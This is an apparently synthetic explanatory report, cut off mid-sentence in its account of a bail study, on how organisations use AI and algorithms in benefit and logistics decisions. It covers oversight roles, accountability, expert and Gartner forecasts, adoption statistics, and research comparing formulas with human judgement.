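# Growing reliance on AI in organisational decisions and logistics: what experts expect, and what happens to accountability, oversight and error correction

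## How AI systems take part in an organisation's decisions

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed score, recommendation or rule to make, or help make, a decision in an organisation. For example, a welfare office might use software to score benefit claims for fraud risk, and a supermarket chain might use it to set how many crates of milk each shop receives the next day. The software need not use artificial intelligence (AI). In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, also counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making.

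Organisations commonly use AI systems in decisions in two ways. In decision support, the system recommends and a person decides. In full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person approving the individual case. Many processes combine the two, and it takes some care to see which parts are which. The organisation that uses a system in its own decisions is the deployer, and the one that built it is the developer. Sometimes the same organisation is both.

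### One claim, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and it uses a machine-learning model of its own to look for fraud among the requests. Its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives enough detail to follow one request. (The model scores requests for advances. Whether someone is entitled to Universal Credit at all is a separate decision.)

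When a claimant asks for an advance, the benefit system first sends the details of the claim to the model. The outcomes of past requests determine how the model weighs those details. Long before the claimant applies, people choose which characteristics of a claim the model uses and which past outcomes count as fraud.

The model then produces a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that the model flags claimants who score above a set threshold, and staff then review them. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold of 0.3 sends 100 requests in a thousand to staff and a threshold of 0.6 sends 20. The lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest people, and statistics cannot determine how many delayed claimants are acceptable to prevent one fraud.

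DWP states that there is no automated decision-making and that a human makes every payment decision, but the same record compares flagged requests with requests "that are approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if the first applies just to the requests that the model flags. The model therefore supports human decisions on flagged requests, while approval is fully automated for requests below the threshold. These automatic decisions favour the claimant, and a mistake costs public money.

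A flagged request goes to an employee as a referral. Unusually, the employee sees no risk rating, is not told that the model generated the referral, and receives a mixture of high-risk cases and randomly selected control cases. The department says it does this because of human bias. The design should also limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. The control cases also allow the model to be compared with random selection, and by DWP's figures it is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. That comparison relies on employees' decisions, so it measures how often staff refused requests, which only approximates how often the requests were fraudulent.

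The employee then approves or declines the request. People whom the model flagged but staff approved wait a median of one extra day, and anyone staff turn down can ask again.

The office must then tell the claimant what happened and why. This notice is important because the claimant is often the first person outside the office who could spot a mistake. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, studied Universal Credit's online accounts in *You reap what you code* (2023) and found that they gave inadequate reasons, notified claimants inconsistently and misstated appeal rights.

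The last stage is appeal. DWP says that claimants can appeal payment decisions "as standard", with no distinct process for the model, so an appeal presumably reviews the refusal but not the score that prompted the check. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a Californian food-benefit case that shows what a working appeal can look like. On 30 June 2020 San Diego County sent a man notice that his benefit would stop on 31 July because his income was over the limit. He asked for a hearing on 6 July, and because he asked in time the county kept paying him. The telephone hearing took place on 16 September, and the decision went against him, which meant that he might have to repay the interim payments. He still had a reason to dispute, a person to dispute it with, and money in the meantime. Contestability means being able, in practice, to challenge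 a decision and have someone reconsider it.

Benefit offices often use AI to choose whom to check, as the Advances model does. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department is testing another model that picks existing claims for review, again with staff deciding. In the United States, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states, which face federal penalties if they make too many payment errors, are spending millions of dollars on untested AI that scans food-stamp applications for likely mistakes.

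### Three places for a person

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor a system and can correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) require an overseer to understand enough to recognise when to act and to have enough control to do so.

*Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from the industry body AI Forum New Zealand, distinguishes three oversight roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. A person "in command" sets the goals and reviews the system's performance over time, without handling individual cases. In the benefit example, the employee who handles a referral is in the loop. An official who watched the day's referrals and could suspend the model during a surge would be on the loop. The managers who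 set the threshold and read the annual figures are in command.

People in these positions can see different things. An employee with one file may notice that a bank statement explains an odd address, but she would need the totals to see that the model flags too many people of a certain age. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer people in some age groups even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. The department decided to retrain the model, but an annual review comes too late to help a claimant whose advance has already been delayed. The EDPS therefore regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, since it is the last chance to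 intervene before an output takes effect, whereas Gaube and colleagues argue for several layers of oversight at once.

A person can take part in a process without having control over the decision. Australia made an assessment tool compulsory in aged care in November 2025. Human assessors gather the information, and the tool then classifies the person's level of funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the assessors could not override the result (an override is a person's decision to depart from the system's output). The process was therefore fully automated once the assessor had gathered the information. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Decision support can also become automated in practice, even when reviewers are allowed to override the output. EDPS argues that if reviewers accept an output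 mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one.

### Fixed rules, statistical predictions and agents

The technology a system uses affects what kind of mistake to expect. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote, so if it is wrong, somebody can in principle find and read the faulty rule. One Dutch municipality uses Avola, a rule engine that encodes the written law on welfare eligibility. Legal experts check the encoding, and caseworkers consult the result when they make their own determinations. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which studied the municipality's public register of algorithms, notes that the register lists Avola as high risk even though its technology is simple.

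Statistical prediction, by contrast, uses rules that a machine-learning system derives from data. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) explains that the system finds patterns connecting inputs with outcomes in past cases and applies them to new ones. The Advances model is a system of this kind. Its mistakes can seldom be traced to a particular line of code, and they tend to appear as patterns across many results.

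An AI agent carries out a task over several steps and can act, for example by placing an order or changing a record. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a user often states the goal in ordinary language, and software around the model supplies tools such as memory and a web browser. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary workflows by their repeating cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent that restocks a shop might read the stock level, send an order, receive a message that the supplier has run out, and order from another supplier that nobody had told it about.

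Definitions of an AI agent differ on how much human involvement remains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every payment. Their scale runs from a user who operates the agent directly, through an approver whom the agent consults at risky steps, to an observer who has activity logs and an off switch. Their approach is better for thinking about organisations because it treats autonomy as a choice that the deployer makes and is accountable for.

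Agents do add unpredictability. Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, calls them "nondeterministic" in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* and says that agencies must keep testing them in use. The prompt for one supermarket-planning agent in *Flowr* (2026) includes an instruction to hold back 10% of stock at the distribution centre for same-day exceptions. A fixed-rule program would apply that rule the same way every night, but only testing can establish how reliably an agent follows it.

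Many of the best-known failures involved simple rules rather than sophisticated systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed money back from benefit recipients, relied on averaging people's annual income. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over government benefits, including cases from Indiana, Idaho and Arkansas that date from 2012 to 2019, before language-model agents existed. One reason is that benefit law consists largely of conditions and amounts, so agencies could turn it into software long before machine learning was practical. The other is that a faulty rule repeats exactly the same error for everyone it covers, as fast as the computer runs. A bad rule that covers a million people will do great harm without any AI if no one can stop it and few can find out how to appeal.

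### Decisions about goods

Warehouses, shops and delivery fleets depend on a different set of decisions. Forecasting estimates how much of each product customers will want, and reordering sets when to buy more and how much. Packing determines which items share a box or a vehicle, and routing determines the order of the vehicle's stops. Assigning work determines which person or robot does which task next. In a robotic warehouse, this means giving each order to a workstation, choosing the storage boxes that hold its items, and scheduling robots to fetch them, as *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026) describes. In most warehouses, people still do the picking, and they spend around half their time travelling between items and drop-off points, according to *New Heuristics for Large-Scale Joint Order Selection, Allocation,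 Batching, and Picking* (2026). Picking often accounts for more than half of a warehouse's operating cost, so a better picking sequence saves a significant amount of money.

Logistics decisions are far more frequent than decisions about rights. DWP's 1.4 million advances a year come to fewer than 4,000 a day, while the Chinese retail network in *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) handles tens of millions of orders a day, each requiring several decisions. Most logistics errors also do less harm. They result in a spoiled crate or a longer drive, whereas a wrongly refused advance may leave someone without money for food.

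The speed of feedback may matter most in deciding how closely people should supervise an AI system. A poor demand forecast shows up within days as empty shelves or discarded stock. A wrongly refused benefit claim looks the same in the department's data as a rightly refused one unless the claimant challenges it, and if the department later trains a model on those data, the mistake will be labelled as a correct decision. This is a good reason to supervise reordering less closely than benefit refusals.

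Logistics decisions depend on one another. *SCOPE* (2026) divides retail restocking into four stages: what each shop stocks, which depot supplies it, how many days pass between deliveries, and which routes the vehicles take. Each choice changes the inputs to the next. More frequent deliveries mean smaller loads but more trips, while less frequent ones leave more stock in the shop. A small forecasting error can therefore affect loads and routes, where its origin is hard to see. By contrast, refusing one person's benefit claim does not alter the next person's file, but the claims share a rule or model, so one flaw in it affects many unconnected people.

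People can also struggle to check logistics systems. Planners at Microsoft confirm plans that an optimisation program produces for shipping servers to data centres. When they cannot see why the program produced a plan, they ask the engineers who built it, which can take days, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025). Assigning work can be a decision about goods or about people. A program that picks a robot's next task is making a decision about goods, but one that sets a worker's pace or shifts is making a decision about a person, even if it runs many times an hour.

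### Accountability and error correction

"Accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes this sense from accountability as a mechanism through which someone can call an official or organisation to account. His definition of the mechanism, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), has become a standard one. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

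When an advance is refused, the actor is DWP or the official its record lists as the senior responsible owner. The forum might be a tribunal, a parliamentary committee, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as an order to pay, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. A body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who can only recommend may still prompt parliament to press the minister. Bovens makes the possibility of consequences part of the definition of accountability, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because DWP's published record helps a forum ask good questions but does not oblige any particular body to ask them.

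Busuioc applies this scheme to AI and keeps people in the role of actor, so responsibility lies with those who build, buy and use the system. She adds that when a system informs a human decision, both how the system reached its output and how that output affected the person's choice need explaining. DWP's design makes the effect on the choice hard to explain, because an employee who never saw the score cannot say how it influenced her, even though it is the reason she was given the file.

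Error correction is separate from accountability and oversight. It means finding a wrong decision, reversing it, repairing the harm and changing the process that produced it. A successful appeal can reverse the decision and perhaps repair some of the harm. Retraining a model changes the process but doesn't repair harm already done.

Oversight, accountability and error correction can fail independently, as two imagined cases show. In both, a government department uses a model to flag benefit claims for staff to check. In the first case, an employee with enough time and full authority examines a flagged claim, misreads a document and refuses it. The department could justify its procedure to any tribunal, but the refusal notice omits the right of appeal, so the claimant gives up and the error stands. Correction has failed even though there was oversight and a tribunal was available. In the second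 case, officials notice that the model flags too many older people. They pay everyone whom staff wrongly refused and retrain the model, but tell no one about the problem. Accountability has failed despite working oversight and correction, because no outsider could ask why the problem had lasted a year.

In the remaining version, a faulty update makes the system refuse requests automatically over a holiday weekend, when nobody on duty can switch it off. Afterwards, a parliamentary committee questions the minister, a tribunal orders payment and the department withdraws the update. Accountability and error correction both work, but only after the claimants have gone without the money when they needed it.

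## What experts and industry expect, and how far adoption has gone

Most experts who answer surveys about AI expect it to play a larger part in decisions, and advisory firms predict the same, with dates and percentages. These predictions often combine the claim that more organisations will use AI with the claim that AI systems will make important decisions without a person's approval. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

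### Two canvassings of experts

In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report on a canvassing they ran at Elon University between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. They invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, academics, officials and campaigners, and 386 responded. Of those who answered the question on timing, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society's key systems within ten years. Asked how far AI would by then "influence, guide or control" what people do and decide, 56% chose "most" or "nearly all" human activity and decisions.

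The exact wording in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* shows that the 56% figure is weaker than it sounds. It combines the 19% of respondents who chose "nearly all" with the 37% who chose "most". It also doesn't refer to a single date, because each respondent answered for the period they had just picked. For 13% of them, that period was ten to twenty years away (the executive summary gives 20 to 30 years, apparently by mistake).

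The bigger problem is that the phrase "influence, guide or control" covers both a satnav that a driver is free to ignore and a system that refuses a loan with nobody checking. Someone who expected AI to influence everything but control nothing could truthfully have chosen "nearly all". So the result does not mean that 56% of respondents expect AI to make most decisions.

Anderson and Rainie call the exercise a non-scientific canvassing of a non-random sample. The organisers chose whom to invite, invitees could pass the link on, and fewer than one in ten replied. About 330 to 360 people answered each question. Because members of the wider population did not have a known chance of selection, statisticians cannot estimate how far the sample's answers might be from the population's.

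Suppose, for illustration, that the 4,000 invitees were evenly split on whether AI would guide most decisions, and that 10% of those who thought so replied, against 8% of those who didn't. The organisers would get 200 replies from one side and 160 from the other, and would report 56%. The survey's 56% is therefore poor evidence that most invitees held this view. An evenly split group would produce a figure of 82% only if one side were more than four times as likely to reply, which seems implausible, so the 82% is fairly good evidence that most invitees expect a larger role for AI. Neither figure can be generalised to all experts.

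A canvassing like this is more useful for collecting reasons, because an argument can be good even if few people make it. The respondents worried most about the loss of human agency. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026), Anderson summarises this concern as a gradual shift, after which people and institutions find it harder to question, contest or even notice what has changed. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation in Denmark, wrote that AI "will diffuse responsibility by design". Others were optimistic, including the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who expects people to cope as they have with earlier technologies. Respondents were divided on whether most people will like the result: 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% the reverse, and 33% equal amounts of each.

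An earlier canvassing, reported in *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), asked about control more directly. In the summer of 2022, Elon and the Pew Research Center invited more than 10,000 people to say whether, by 2035, the designers of AI-powered systems would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

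This 56% matches the later one by coincidence. The 2022 question was about whether people would have control, while the later one was about how many activities and decisions AI would affect. With the invented reply rates above, an evenly split group would also produce the 2022 result. In the web version of Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the organisers caution that the numbers "alone do not tell the story" and explain that they asked the question to draw out reasons.

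Those who answered no argued that the companies and governments behind these systems have little incentive to give individuals more control, that people choose convenience, and that the technology is too complex for most users to direct. Those who answered yes expected regulation and customer demand to protect human control. One of them, the digital strategist Jon Lebkowsky, predicted that AI would stay in a supporting role where decisions have critical consequences.

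The 2022 question was also about people's control over decisions in their own lives, which differs from an organisation's control over its systems. For example, a benefit office could have complete control of its fraud model while claimants had none. J. Nathan Matias, who leads a technology research group at Cornell University, made a similar point, writing that society would be asking "which humans are in control" and whether anyone would hold them accountable. Respondents on both sides disagreed about control but largely agreed that digital tools would become an integral part of people's decisions.

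### Gartner's forecasts for 2028 and 2031

Gartner is an advisory company that sells research and runs conferences for clients including the managers who buy and run AI systems. It advertises both in its press releases, so it benefits if these managers believe that change is coming quickly and that they need guidance. This doesn't make its forecasts wrong, but the press releases don't explain how it arrived at its percentages, so outsiders can only examine the definitions and Gartner's past record.

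In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2031 companies would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention. Gartner's announcement does not define "disruption", "resolved" or "intervention", and someone would need all three definitions to check the prediction in 2031. A company could also exceed 60% while people still made every decision that could seriously hurt the business. Suppose a company has 1,000 disruptions in a year. In 950 of them, a lorry is late and software books a new unloading slot. In the other 50, a port closes or a supplier goes bankrupt, and managers spend days finding alternatives. The company has then resolved 95% of its disruptions without human intervention.

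The forecast is also hard to reconcile with another of Gartner's. In April, Gartner (2026) estimated that 5% of enterprises using supply chain software had adopted features based on AI agents in 2025, and predicted that 60% would have done so by 2030. If 40% of these enterprises still have no agents in 2030, the rest would have to resolve nearly all their disruptions without people for the overall share resolved that way to reach 60% in 2031. Both forecasts could be right if the adopters are large companies with most of the disruptions, or if Gartner also counts older kinds of automation.

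Gartner's advice to supply chain managers is more cautious than its headline. Because the technology is immature and data is poor, Gartner recommends fully automating only low-risk decisions for now, and using AI to support human judgement when more is at stake.

Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will be using AI agents to make routine decisions by 2028. Gartner does not specify in the announcement whether "governments" means only national governments or also states and town councils, or how much a government must automate to count. On a loose reading, a country that uses an agent only to renew parking permits would count the same as one that runs its whole benefit system with agents. Counting AI uses in government would not show whether the prediction had come true either, because a list of tools such as chatbots and fraud models does not show who approves the decisions.

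In the same announcement, Gartner also forecasts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI and a "human-in-the-loop" for all automated decisions affecting services to citizens. Gartner doesn't seem to mean that a person would approve every decision, since it describes people keeping authority over "exceptions, appeals, and high-risk cases". Requiring approval for every decision would also rule out much of the automation in the first forecast. Together, the two forecasts describe governments that automate easy cases and leave hard ones to staff, which is a much more modest prediction than the headline suggests.

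People can also overstate a forecast when they repeat it. The headline of Pollock (2025) is *Gartner: Half of business decisions to be automated by AI by 2027*, but the article's first sentence gives Gartner's prediction as "augmented or automated". A manager who reads an AI-written summary before choosing a supplier has made an augmented decision. If such cases count, half is a plausible figure for 2027, but readers can infer little from it about how many decisions AI systems will make.

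### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in AI adoption, surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months.

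Comparisons with earlier years need care because the bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for marketing emails might have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. Adoption was still growing before the change, however. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the adoption rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

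The results also depend on who answers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special set of AI questions in the Census survey. They counted firms equally and then weighted them by employment, so that larger firms counted for more. Allen also reports a survey of individuals. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific.

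| Who answered, and when | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | Using AI in a business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | Using AI in a business function | 32% |
| US individuals, November 2025 (Allen) | Using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Software managers, May and June 2025 (Gartner) | Piloting, deploying or having deployed some form of AI agent | 75% |
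| The same managers | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |

Differences in who was surveyed and what was counted explain most of the spread. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employment nearly doubles the Census figure. Individuals may use chatbots that their employer doesn't know about. Gartner's 75% comes from larger organisations and includes pilots, so a company testing one agent in one office counts the same as one that runs them everywhere.

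Use also varies by industry. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* draws on the same Census questions and places information, professional services, education and finance well ahead nationally, while transportation, agriculture and construction lag. This suggests that Gartner's supply chain forecast starts from a low base, at least among the firms that move the goods. (Many supply chain decisions happen at manufacturers and retailers, so the transportation figure is only a rough guide.)

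### Why using AI is different from letting it decide

A business that uses AI in a business function would answer yes to the Census question, whether or not it has delegated decisions to AI. That includes a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to word a menu, and a supermarket chain that lets a model order stock for 500 shops without anyone approving the orders.

Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027* describes levels of authority that Gartner uses for agents. An advisory agent makes a recommendation and a person carries it out. At the next level, an agent can change a record or send a message, but only after a person has approved that particular action. Companies at either level can truthfully report that they have deployed agents, even though a person still makes the final decision.

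Gartner's survey of software managers asked about use and autonomy separately. Three-quarters of the managers were at least piloting some kind of AI agent, but only 15% were even considering agents that need no human oversight. They also gave reasons for the gap, with only 13% strongly agreeing that they had the right governance in place for agents, and only 19% reporting high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Gartner sells advice on governing AI, so it has some interest in finding that governance is the obstacle. The survey is also more than a year old, and the 15% may well be higher now. Still, a fivefold gap is too large for question wording to explain.

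Even this survey counts organisations rather than decisions. A company that lets an agent reorder printer paper would count as a user of autonomous agents, and so would one that lets an agent dismiss employees. To measure delegated authority, researchers would have to ask what share of a given kind of decision takes effect without approval, how much harm a wrong decision does, and who can reverse it.

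Figures for AI use can also understate how much organisations have automated. Suppose a firm's warehouse program orders 200 boxes whenever stock falls below 50. The firm might reasonably tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI, because the program follows a fixed rule, even though it places every order without human approval.

An agent's formal level of authority can also understate its influence, because staff may approve whatever it proposes. The 15% figure is therefore better evidence of what organisations intend than of how much control their staff have.

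### How earlier forecasts turned out

Gartner has been predicting for more than a decade that organisations will delegate decisions to software, and some of its deadlines have passed. Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2020 software agents "outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. It excluded the automated systems of the time, because people still controlled the legal and financial arrangements around them, and it expected the new agents to hold their own money. This almost certainly didn't happen. Five years after the deadline, most of the managers in Gartner's own survey were not considering agents that work without human oversight.

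Gartner also predicted in its 2015 list that more than 3 million workers would have a "robo-boss" by 2018. It described supervision based on measured output and customer ratings. It is hard to say whether the prediction came true, because that depends on what counts as a robo-boss. The forecast may well have been right if the term covers an app that assigns a courier's jobs and tracks the ratings, but this is much more doubtful if the software must also be able to discipline or dismiss the courier without a manager.

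Gartner has worded its forecast about managers' work in two ways, one broader than the other. Gartner (2019) predicted that 69% of "what a manager currently does" would be automated by 2024, including approving expenses and onboarding new employees. Three months later, the headline of Gartner (2020) applied the 69% only to managers' routine work, but the text below it applied almost the same figure to their whole workload. If routine work fills half of a manager's week, automating 69% of it would save about a third of the week, half as much as automating 69% of all the manager's work.

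The broader version of Gartner's prediction failed, at least in the United States. About a year after the deadline, firms that used AI in any business function accounted for only 32% of employment. Even if those firms had handed all their managers' tasks to AI, it would have been doing only about 32% of all managerial work, less than half of what Gartner predicted. This estimate assumes that managers are spread across firms in roughly the same way as other employees. It excludes ordinary expense software because Gartner's 2020 announcement was about AI and "emerging technologies" such as virtual assistants and chatbots.

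Executives have made similar predictions. The World Economic Forum surveyed 800 of them for *Deep Shift* (2015), and nearly half expected an AI system to sit on a company's board of directors by 2025, according to Business Standard's *Robot in board room?* A single company could have fulfilled this prediction by giving software a board seat, so even if it had come true, it would have been weak evidence of how companies make decisions.

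Forecasts of AI use have been more accurate. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports on a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations were much closer by the fourth quarter of 2025, when just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months. Just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. This is some reason to trust firms' current expectation of a further small rise. It doesn't show that they forecast better than Gartner, because six months is a far easier horizon than five years and firms have some control over whether their own plans come true.

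Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of the software applications businesses use would include AI agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. Software vendors could fulfil this prediction by adding agents to their products, even if no customer turns them on.

The prediction that more organisations will use AI is therefore well supported, and the rise will probably continue. There is much less support for the prediction that AI systems will gain unsupervised authority over important decisions. Experts were divided about human control when Elon and Pew surveyed them in 2022, and Gartner itself still advises companies to limit full automation to low-risk decisions. But this is not evidence that people will stay in charge. If a company that already uses AI stops requiring approval for one kind of decision after another, the adoption figures will not change,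 because the company will give the Census Bureau the same answer as before.

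## The case for giving algorithms more of the decisions

An organisation may have good reason to stop requiring human approval for some kinds of decision. The argument is older than modern AI and comes mostly from psychology and economics. Its supporters say that people decide similar cases differently, and that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts. They add that an organisation can test and repair a written procedure more easily than an employee's judgement.

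### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical, or mechanical, prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. For example, a parole board could read a prisoner's file and discuss it, or a clerk could add up points for age, past convictions and conduct in prison.

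Both methods can use the same information, including people's impressions. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, list interviewers' ratings among the possible inputs. A parole formula could therefore include a prison officer's opinion of the prisoner, if the officer recorded it as a number. Meehl asked whether a person or a formula should combine the information.

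Meehl's book drew on about 20 comparisons. By 2000 there were 136, which *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined in a meta-analysis. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. A later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the clinicians' figure at no more than 5%, but the meta-analysis's own range is safer to use.

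That leaves roughly half the studies without a clear winner. When the two methods tie, the formula is still the better choice in practice, because it costs very little to apply once it is built. But its advantage in accuracy is modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

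Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses statistical decision theory to explain Meehl's result and its limits. The problems Meehl studied had few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and researchers judged the predictions only on average. Under those conditions, the theory favours following the frequencies in past cases.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them would complete parole successfully. A formula can't tell them apart, so it predicts success for all 100 and is right 70 times. A parole board knows that about 30 will fail and tries to pick them out. If its hunches are no better than chance, only 9 of the 30 it picks would have failed, and the board will be right 58 times in all. To match the formula, the board would have to pick 15 of the 30 correctly.

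Judging on average also harms some individuals. If 70 of the 100 prisoners would fail, by the same reasoning the formula refuses everyone, including the 30 who would have succeeded. No other policy that uses only the file would make fewer mistakes, but each of those 30 could fairly complain that nobody had considered their case. How much weight to give that complaint is a moral and legal question that evidence about accuracy can't settle.

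Meehl himself described a case in which a person should depart from the formula. Past behaviour may suggest that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he'll stay at home. Officials sometimes have such information. But staff who can override a formula when they know about a broken leg can also override it on a hunch, and in the parole example hunches made the predictions worse.

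### Different answers to the same case

Meehl compared experts with formulas, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compared experts with one another. They argue in their 2021 book *Noise* that "wherever there is judgment, there is noise", as strategy+business reports in *How noisy is your company*. By noise they mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, whereas bias is an error in the same direction each time.

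*Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. According to a summary of the article, one person's decisions can also vary with mood and even the weather. In a working paper on American criminal justice, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-author describe both kinds of inconsistency among judges, who differ from one another and from day to day.

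It is tempting to think that noise does little harm because the errors cancel out. Suppose the correct payment on an insurance claim is £1,000. In one office every employee awards £1,100. In another, half the employees award £900 and half £1,100, so the average is exactly right. Every claimant in both offices still receives the wrong amount, and the typical error is £100 in each. Statisticians express this by splitting the average squared error into two parts:

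average squared error = bias² + noise²

The first office has a bias of £100 and no noise, and the second has no bias and noise of £100. An auditor who looked only at average payments would find the bias but miss the noise.

A fixed formula removes this kind of noise, because the same inputs always produce the same output. But a formula can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt's was, so moving from staff to a formula reduces total error only if the formula's bias is smaller than the staff's bias and noise combined.

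The argument is also weaker for agents built on language models, whose answers to the same file may vary. An organisation that replaces its claims staff with such an agent will have to measure the agent's noise as it would measure the staff's, by submitting the same files repeatedly and comparing the answers.

Organisations can also reduce noise without handing the decision to an algorithm. If four employees judge a case independently and the organisation averages their answers, the noise falls by half, though the labour cost quadruples. Checklists and shared scales cost less. The evidence on noise is therefore a good reason for many offices to change how they make decisions, but only sometimes a reason for full automation.

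### What the bail study simulated

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so it is a natural test for machine learning. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict risk from information such as the current charge and previous record. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the study's main results means failing to appear.

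The researchers could see outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date. Judges also see things that the records omit, so a model trained on those outcomes can underestimate the risk of releasing everyone. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and a judge releases the 60 who arrive with a relative or an employer. Six of them (10%) fail to appear, so a model trained on those 60 will predict 10% for the whole group. If 12 of the 40 jailed defendants would also have failed to appear, the true rate is 18%, and releasing all 100 is much riskier than the model predicts.

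Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to get around this problem. The court assigned cases to judges in a way that was close to random, so a lenient judge and a strict judge saw similar defendants on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict judge releases 80. The comparison then works as follows:

1. Take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
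2. Have the model pick the 10 it rates as riskiest and treat them as jailed, which leaves 80.
3. Count how many of those 80 failed to appear.
4. Compare the count with the strict judge's 80 released defendants.

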